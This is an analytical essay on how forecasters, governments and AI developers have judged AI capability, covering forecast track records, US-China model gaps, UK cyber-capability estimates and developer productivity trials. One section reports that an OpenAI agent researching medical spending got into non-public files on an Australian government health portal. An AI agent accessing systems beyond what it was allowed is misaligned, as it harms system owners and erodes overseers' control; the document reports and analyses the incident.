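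The panel's longer-range forecasts imply a much sharper slowdown. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. If the horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it would need to double only every two and a half to three years to meet that date. The two medians can reflect different people's answers, so perhaps no single expert gave both forecasts. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 3.4 hours to eight by the middle of 2027, well before the median expert's date. The superforecasters' median date was 2028.

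Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are harder to score. The median expert on the panel gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expects this agreement by 2050. Strictly, this is a forecast of the panel's opinion rather than AGI's arrival. The same distinction has already caused confusion over another question, which asked people to predict the panel's later answers. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute corrected its account of that question after readers objected.

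Surveys of AI researchers also show that forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues compare two surveys from successive years. In the later one, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the earlier survey. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. It is hard to see why two events that sound so similar should be nearly 70 years apart. A 13-year shift in a single year suggests either that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the surveys, was very strong evidence or that many researchers had not thought hard about their earlier answers.

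Todd cites a later survey, from December 2024, in which the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI. The best-documented example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. It described month by month how AI might automate its own development and surpass humans at almost everything by the end of 2027.

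Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their own AI 2027 scenario in February 2026 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They estimated that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year's worth of predicted progress took about 18 months. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

The individual results vary a lot. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 66% as fast as the group's published graph showed, but that graph contained an error. Progress was 104% as fast as the underlying model implied. It seems fair to grade the group on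 the graph, since that is what readers saw in 2025, but the 104% figure is a better guide to whether its reasoning was sound.

Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for publishing numbers that could embarrass them, but they also chose how to combine the results. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories, which they think is a worse method, gives 75% or 84%, depending on the type of average.

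The scenario was also faster than its authors' central forecasts. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo moved his estimate to around 2030 and said his timelines had already been longer than 2027 when the scenario was published, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Critics who treated 2027 as his best guess were therefore judging a forecast he had not quite made, though the title suggested it.

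Forecast dates for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have also moved in both directions. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecasts have come down over time from about 50 years away to about five. During 2025, however, the median date moved later.

A later forecast date for AGI does not by itself show that the earlier forecast was wrong. Suppose forecasters think AGI has a constant 13% chance of arriving each year. Their median date will always be about five years away, so it will become a year later with every year that AGI fails to arrive, even though they haven't changed their minds about the pace of progress. To find a real change of view, we would need to compare how many years away forecasters expected AGI to be at each point. On Metaculus, that number has fallen over the long run.

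Company leaders and famous scientists have made some of the boldest predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled forecasts, a prediction of an Olympiad gold medal. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, would join the workforce that year. But the site picks the most prominent public predictions, which are more likely to be extreme.

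Todd judges the executives less harshly. He thinks someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Both judgements can be right, because a forecast that comes true a year late counts as a failure in the ledger. A government preparing for a new kind of cyberattack can tolerate a warning that comes a year early, but an investor or a student choosing a career may not be able to.

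Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. The remark is notable because he had strong commercial reasons to say the opposite. Without a dated forecast, however, nobody can tell how large his error was.

### Do forecasters underrate scores and overrate effects?

These overestimates suggest that people tend to underrate how well AI will score on tests and overrate what it will do in the world. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has similarly argued that models become impressive at the pace optimists predict, but useful only at the slower pace sceptics predict.

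A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 allows a direct comparison, because it asked about both. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports these results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
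| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

(Where there are two starting values, the second takes account of OpenAI's o3 model.)

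These forecasters predicted test scores fairly well. They were an unusual group, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Even so, the group was too high on only one benchmark. It was about right on two and too low on two, and it underestimated revenue by almost half.

Revenue is a practical effect, so this result goes against the pattern, as does the share of work tasks that people do with AI's help. Todd says most panelists expected this share to be 4% at the end of 2025, but it was 5.7%. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

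People have overestimated a narrower range of things. Several of the failed predictions were about AI replacing people or working without them, and the 2025 forecasters expected the public to worry about AI more than it did. But the executives who overestimated agents were mostly not the survey participants who underestimated revenue, so this does not show that any one group tends to make both errors.

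There is better evidence that test scores themselves overstate usefulness. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog cites a METR study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. When maintainers did the grading, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8. A forecaster could predict the scores perfectly and still expect too much practical help by treating each passed test as finished work.

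### Slow growth, old baselines or bad measures?

Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate compounding, fits Todd's mistake about benchmark scores better than it fits the low revenue forecasts. Many participants who explained their revenue forecasts were multiplying, as someone who understands compounding would. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold.

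The forecasters also started from an old number. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline. If forecasters had applied the same multiple to the later total, they would have predicted about $21.8 billion. That would have removed 40% of the error, and the rest came from expecting too little growth.

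Anchoring on older rates of progress explains more of the record. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the earlier rate, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the two. The panel's median forecast for the time horizon implied a doubling every seven months, which looks like the same compromise or something more cautious. This approach may have been reasonable, because a year of fast progress could have been a temporary burst. A forecaster who always trusted the latest trend would have overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

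Poor measures help explain why the errors go both ways. Progress looks slower than it is when models near the maximum score on a benchmark, and models look more useful than they are when a benchmark ignores the quality of their work. The time horizon is also hard to translate into dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows how long a horizon a model would need before a company preferred it to its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters who agree on every measurement can therefore still disagree by years about when that will happen.

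Forecasters changed their minds quickly during 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), whose author works at METR, reported that forecasts made on 14 January had proved much too conservative within a month. The Redwood Research post describes a similar but more gradual change. Its author gave little weight to one pair of models beating expectations, since some models are bound to, but gave more weight when the next one did too, roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes.

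Kokotajlo's dates moved back and forth. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that by April he had moved his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of a new version of METR's test and results for newer models. Then, in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this very unexpected. They now put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and all of them forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Nine months earlier, two of them had judged the scenario too fast.

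The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argued that people should have made a large part of this revision months earlier, since the companies had already been describing their own pace. This resembles what Jervis observed about evidence that arrives in small pieces. An AI company also gains from appearing to move fast, so an outside estimate deserves more trust than the company's own. That was a better reason to wait, but it justified giving the companies' statements less weight, not ignoring them. Zvi put the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people who had updated too late were now overcorrecting.

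## How have governments judged AI capability?

Governments use estimates of AI capability to set export controls, warn companies about cyberattacks and decide how much to spend. They need to know how their country compares with its rivals and what the best models can now do. They have misjudged both, and corrected at least one mistake within months.

### What Americans said about China before and after R1

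In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had chaired a US national commission on AI and security, said that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem at length before answering. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, describes R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI had first shown o1 only four months before R1's release. A week after R1 came out, President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. In June his AI adviser, David Sacks, put China's lag at perhaps three to six months.

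For both estimates to be right, Chinese developers would have had to close at least 18 months of the gap in the 13 months between the estimates. That would have required at least 31 months of progress in 13, about 2.4 times the American pace. More likely, Schmidt's figure was too high, or he had in mind something broader than models, such as chips and capital.

Schmidt had changed his mind before R1's release. In December 2024 he said that China had caught up remarkably over the previous six months, and he named DeepSeek. The evidence was already available, but it took the shock of the release to make most of Washington notice it, much as Jervis's account of belief would predict.

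Some of the reaction to R1 probably went too far. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That must be an exaggeration, but a model can match a rival's test scores without winning many of its customers.

### How CAISI measures the gap

The US government now publishes its own measurements of AI capability. Trump's AI Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to evaluate leading Chinese models. In an early evaluation published by NIST, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind the best American ones. In November 2025, it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models.

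CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that the model was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own published scores implied a lag of about two months.

CAISI borrows its method from exam marking. It treats models as students, each with an ability θ, and tasks as questions, each with a difficulty δ:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five subject areas. It puts ability on a scale where every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. To express the gap in months, CAISI looks for the date when American models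 were at V4's level. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
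| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Cybersecurity (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 is close to the American models in the first three rows and well behind in the last three, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 look worst. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

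Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data. *How far behind are open models* compares separate sets of public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The comparison is weakened because researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which run the models badly. This is less of a problem for CAISI, which ran DeepSeek V4 itself.

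Both organisations had an interest in the result. DeepSeek wants customers, and NIST describes CAISI as a key element in its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI's estimate makes the rival look weaker, unlike the Air Force's forecasts during the missile gap. An agency can gain by reassuring people as well as by alarming them, so figures from people who work for neither side are useful.

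### Four months, eight months or 3%

Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models since January had lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch had put the lag at three months in October 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), looked only at hacking skills and reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

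| Assessor | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed models, general | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Chinese and American models, five subjects | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, general | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6–7 months |

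Epoch and AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. American companies release some open-weight models, and Chinese companies keep some of their models closed. But the leading open-weight models in these comparisons come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai).

The figures are less precise than they look. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The low end would put it slightly below GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and the high end would put it above Epoch's central score for GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. The true range for the lag is probably narrower than this suggests, because an error in the index would move both models' scores together. Even so, the change from three months to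 four is weak evidence that the lag has grown.

A lag in months can also hide a large gap in ability. AISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models from February. That put it only four months behind, but in those months Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps that AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models.

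Percentages can make the gap look even smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence reported on 5 October that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind, compared with 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The figure came from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. But the DeepSeek model lost about 14% more marks than Anthropic's, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

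### Computing power and adoption

An analyst who compared computing power would have seen a much bigger American lead. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, but if it is roughly right, Moonshot used about an eleventh of the computing power. Kimi K2.5 still scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index.

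Moonshot could do this partly because training methods improve, so a later model needs less computing power to reach the same score. Another possible reason is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies believe Chinese ones rely on it, which several of the Chinese companies deny. Distillation matters for forecasts because a developer that depends on it can follow the leader closely but will struggle to overtake, and will fall back if the leader finds a way to prevent it.

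By late November, computing power looked like the better guide to what would happen next. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and that Zhipu had allegedly delayed releases because it lacked chips. It suggests that Chinese models' lag of three to six months could grow to nine.

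This came seven weeks after the report of a 3% gap. The two claims don't directly conflict, because the nine months is a prediction about the effect of new restrictions, while the 3% is a gap in scores on one benchmark. Tom's Hardware also cites an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, where the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47. The firm had recently changed how it calculated the index, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the added tests. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, had already argued that an earlier version was unrepresentative and made open models look too close to the frontier.

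Findings also become less specific as people repeat them. Epoch's October figure, a lag of six to seven months, applied to cyber skills, but Tom's Hardware describes it as a gap "in intelligence".

Measuring adoption gives a different result again, because customers care about price. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company with a task that either model can do has little reason to pay about 45 times as much. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the change since R1 is that the Chinese models of mid-2026 can do much of the coding work that businesses pay for. The Straits Times reports that cheaper Chinese models were narrowing the gap in users, although Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst thinks China's AI industry may not make a profit until 2030.

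No single measure of the "gap with China" suits every decision. Officials who want to know how soon criminals will have a new hacking tool should look at how far open-weight models lag in cyber scores. Those who worry about who will lead in 2028 should pay more attention to chips, and those who worry about dependence on foreign software should look at adoption.

### Being behind and catching up

In July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that China's advances had left American AI policy at a crossroads. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, says she thinks much of this alarm is misplaced. She points out that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or even winning. She thinks many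 of them "are still living in the DeepSeek shock", and that they mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and single examples for the whole picture.

Her second charge, which is Kitchen's distinction between resources and power, is fair. But a country can be behind and still catching up, like the rival in the opening growth example, so evidence that China is behind does not refute the claim that the gap is closing. The measurements disagree on whether it is. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag had shortened by July, while Epoch's estimate of the general lag was about the same in May as the previous autumn.

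### AISI's two corrections

A government can also rank every country correctly and still underrate what AI can do. AISI's record on hacking skills shows how quickly estimates of AI capability can change. AISI measures these skills with an 80% time horizon like METR's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. By May, when it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend. A 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes after a year if it doubled every eight months, and to 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

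AISI handled this well by publishing the superseded estimates next to the new results and saying that it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. But it had made the February estimate internally, so outsiders did not learn of it for about three months. The message did reach ministers. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a statement reposted by longform.social that cyber capabilities were advancing "much faster than we expected".

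The measurement has weaknesses. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on those six. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could no longer use the test to find where the model would fail. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, because without the limit the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models easier to compare over time but understates what an attacker with a larger budget could do. When AISI left out any single earlier model, the 4.7-month figure moved only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

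The eight-month estimate was wrong, but that does not make it a misjudgement by the standard used here. AISI had few models to fit a trend to, and it revised the estimate within three months as evidence came in.

### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

If capability doubles every d months, an assessment that is t months old understates it by this factor:

understatement = 2^(t/d)

| Doubling time | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
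|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

If the horizon doubles every four months, a government that assesses AI once a year will underestimate the horizon by a factor of eight just before its next assessment. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the factor is about 3.3. If officials take three months to clear a report for publication and then rely on it for a year, the factor in the four-month case rises to more than 13. An estimate of a foreign economy that grows at 5% a year is out by only 5% after twelve months, which is why annual reviews worked tolerably well for earlier rivalries.

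These factors apply to the length of task a model can complete, and completing tasks eight times as long does not make a model eight times as dangerous.

Officials can reduce the problem without running more tests by including a trend in the assessment. Suppose the true doubling time is four months and they assume eight. After a year, their estimate will be too low by a factor of 2.8, compared with 8 if they had treated the year-old measurement as current.

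An estimate of the lag between countries can stay accurate for longer. If both sides improve at the same pace, a finding that China is eight months behind will still be correct a year later. But if progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in what the models can do. An eight-month lag amounts to a 2.2-fold difference in the length of tasks models can complete when that length doubles every seven months, and a fourfold difference when it doubles every four.

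### Who is responsible for assessing AI?

CAISI's formal duties are close to net assessment. According to NIST, they cover American and foreign AI systems, the use of foreign systems, the state of international competition and the security risks of adversaries' models. That is a much broader job than a British admiral or a CIA uranium analyst had. But CAISI is also the main point of contact for American AI companies, so it depends on the goodwill of firms whose products it assesses. Other officials in the Commerce Department write the chip rules that affect how fast Chinese developers can improve. If those officials track chips and CAISI tracks test scores, the department could have both kinds of evidence without combining them. This is an inference from how the government divides the work, not a documented failure.

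In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, judges AI capability. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, so its findings can reach the top of government quickly. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses, also uses some of the same results, whereas in 1949 nobody told the CIA's analysts about the radioactive dust from the Soviet atomic test.

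The arrangement does not solve the problem of access. Anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4, but a government usually needs the company's help to test an unreleased American one. AISI raised its assessment of Mythos Preview after receiving a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Without that version, AISI's published assessment would have been too low, and no new product on the market would have revealed the error. CAISI's eight-month figure also leaves out any models that developers in either country have not yet released.

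Overextension is harder to find in these cases. AISI may be short of long tasks because it has too much to do, but such tasks are slow and expensive for anyone to build. A proper test of the explanation would compare how many mistakes institutes with different workloads made.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into non-public files on a website for Australian health statistics. The files held no patient records, and ministers called the harm minor, but the government was slow to learn of the intrusion. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had not noticed it (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

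Documents tabled in parliament in November provide most of the dates, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out:

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
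| 11 September | Staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the problem | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman about a week earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but the company had not yet formally told the government anything.

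Motivated reasoning and old beliefs explain little of this, because officials cannot resist evidence they have not seen. Divided assessment explains the last nine days, when one agency knew and the national AI Safety Institute did not. Most of the delay came earlier, inside OpenAI, so better coordination in Canberra would not have shortened it. A shortage of staff may have played a part, but Services Australia had a security centre that worked around the clock, and the email went somewhere else first.

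A pattern of late reports about minor incidents would distort a national assessment, though a single late report would have little effect. If the rate of such incidents doubled every four months and the government always heard of them 83 days late, it would see about 62% of the current rate.

On 10 November Albanese accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review but did not publish its findings, so outsiders still cannot tell whether government staff could have detected the access. One recommendation asks the government to "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), though some reports say that Australia will require it. If the time limit began when a company discovered an incident, even an instant report would have saved only 29 of the 83 days, unless OpenAI knew before 12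 August. To save the other 54, companies would have to monitor their own agents more closely.

Australian officials had judged the general danger correctly. By May, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* had warned agencies of an expected step change in AI capability and of the risk to old systems. The portal was one of those systems, and the responsible minister later asked staff to replace it (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). At the time of the hack, an agency had not yet acted on the warning, perhaps because it had had only a few weeks to do so.

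The same advisory told agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* (2026). This is sensible security advice, since a better model is no substitute for fixing an old website. But officials who never use the best models may find it harder to judge what those models can do, and will depend more on specialists and on the companies that build them.

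### Is refusing to slow down a misjudgement?

The American government may understand AI well and still choose not to slow its development, though some critics treat its unwillingness to do so as proof that it does not understand the technology. Officials might accept all of AISI's measurements and still think the benefits of faster progress outweigh the risks, or that China would not slow down in return.

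The size of the American lead could still affect the decision. In an essay that Qian quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. By that rule, CAISI's estimate would allow a delay of about eight months. Epoch's would allow closer to four, if open-weight models are a fair stand-in for Chinese ones. An official who refused any delay because China was already level would be making a misjudgement, since his own government's evaluators contradict that claim.

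When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody gave her a clear answer. She concludes that the problem is more psychological than factual. A more generous reading is that an official who thinks losing the lead would be a disaster has reason to want a wide margin. He might believe CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead and still plan for two months, as the Army's intelligence chief did with Soviet missiles in 1960. But he should be able to say how much margin he wants. If no lead would ever be large enough, a better estimate of China's progress would not change the policy.

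## Do AI developers judge their own systems better?

Developers can test their models long before release, and they have the training records and logs of the models' behavior. Their own systems still surprise them, which suggests that access to this evidence isn't enough to judge a system accurately.

One test of whether close contact helps involves people who use AI at work every day.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

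*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced programmers who work on large open-source projects. Each programmer listed real tasks from their own project and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Most used a code editor called Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

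The researchers measured the effect like this:

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

| Estimate | Effect on time | A 100-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, before the tasks | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers, after the study | −20% | 80 minutes |
| 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| **Measured** | **+19%** | **119 minutes** |

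The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain.

The programmers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest. They also timed their own work, and the evidence of a slowdown came from those records. But each programmer completed only about 15 tasks and never did the same task both with and without AI. A 19% difference is hard to notice across seven or eight tasks done each way when some take minutes and others take hours. This explains why they missed the slowdown, but not why they thought AI had sped them up. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have assumed that it also took less time.

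The machine-learning experts are more relevant to AI companies because some of them worked at leading ones. As a group, they did no better than the economists, and both groups were less accurate than the programmers.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the result. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, which left less for AI to add, and AI tools may help more with new or unfamiliar code. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant says he kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial because he did not want to risk having to do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, where AI might have saved him more time.

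### The follow-up, and the tasks nobody would do without AI

This problem was much worse when METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, starting in August 2025. The new study had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

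METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held some tasks back. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

A programmer might have ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI. If AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to 2 hours each, it reduces the total from 100 hours to 76. But if the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the study, the researchers will measure no effect.

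METR calls its data only very weak evidence for how much the speed-up has grown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a re-analysis, estimates speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the assumptions. Its author chose some of those assumptions because they favour a high figure.

The programmers were wrong in early 2025 to believe in a 20% speed-up, but a similar speed-up may have been real a year later. In that case, someone who kept the belief without ever checking it would have become roughly right without learning anything.

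Faster individuals also do not guarantee a faster organisation. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data that the firm Faros AI collected from the work records of 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster.

### What staff surveys can show

AI companies ask their own employees similar questions. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, according to a summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* by the aggregator gentic.news. *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying snippets out of chatbots to delegating hours of work to agents.

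Even if the estimate is right, research may not be going four times as fast. The Decoder notes that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and connects this to Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does half of a job four times as fast, the whole job goes 1.6 times as fast. Even doing that half instantly would only double the overall speed.

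METR (2026) still considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence, because they are cheap and can cover questions that would otherwise be too hard to study. It worries mainly that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey was small, had answer options that were too coarse, and provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on the original evidence alone.

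Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but its survey was not a good reason to think so. The reviewers also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work itself, a possibility the argument did not cover.

### Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 both companies published measures that relied less on what their staff believed. Anthropic's index rates its research and development work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reviewed internal records, including Slack messages, and found that Claude led 26% of the work in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says the share was less than 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says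 Claude now leads a quarter of work* says it started at 1% in March. None of the work had reached AL5.

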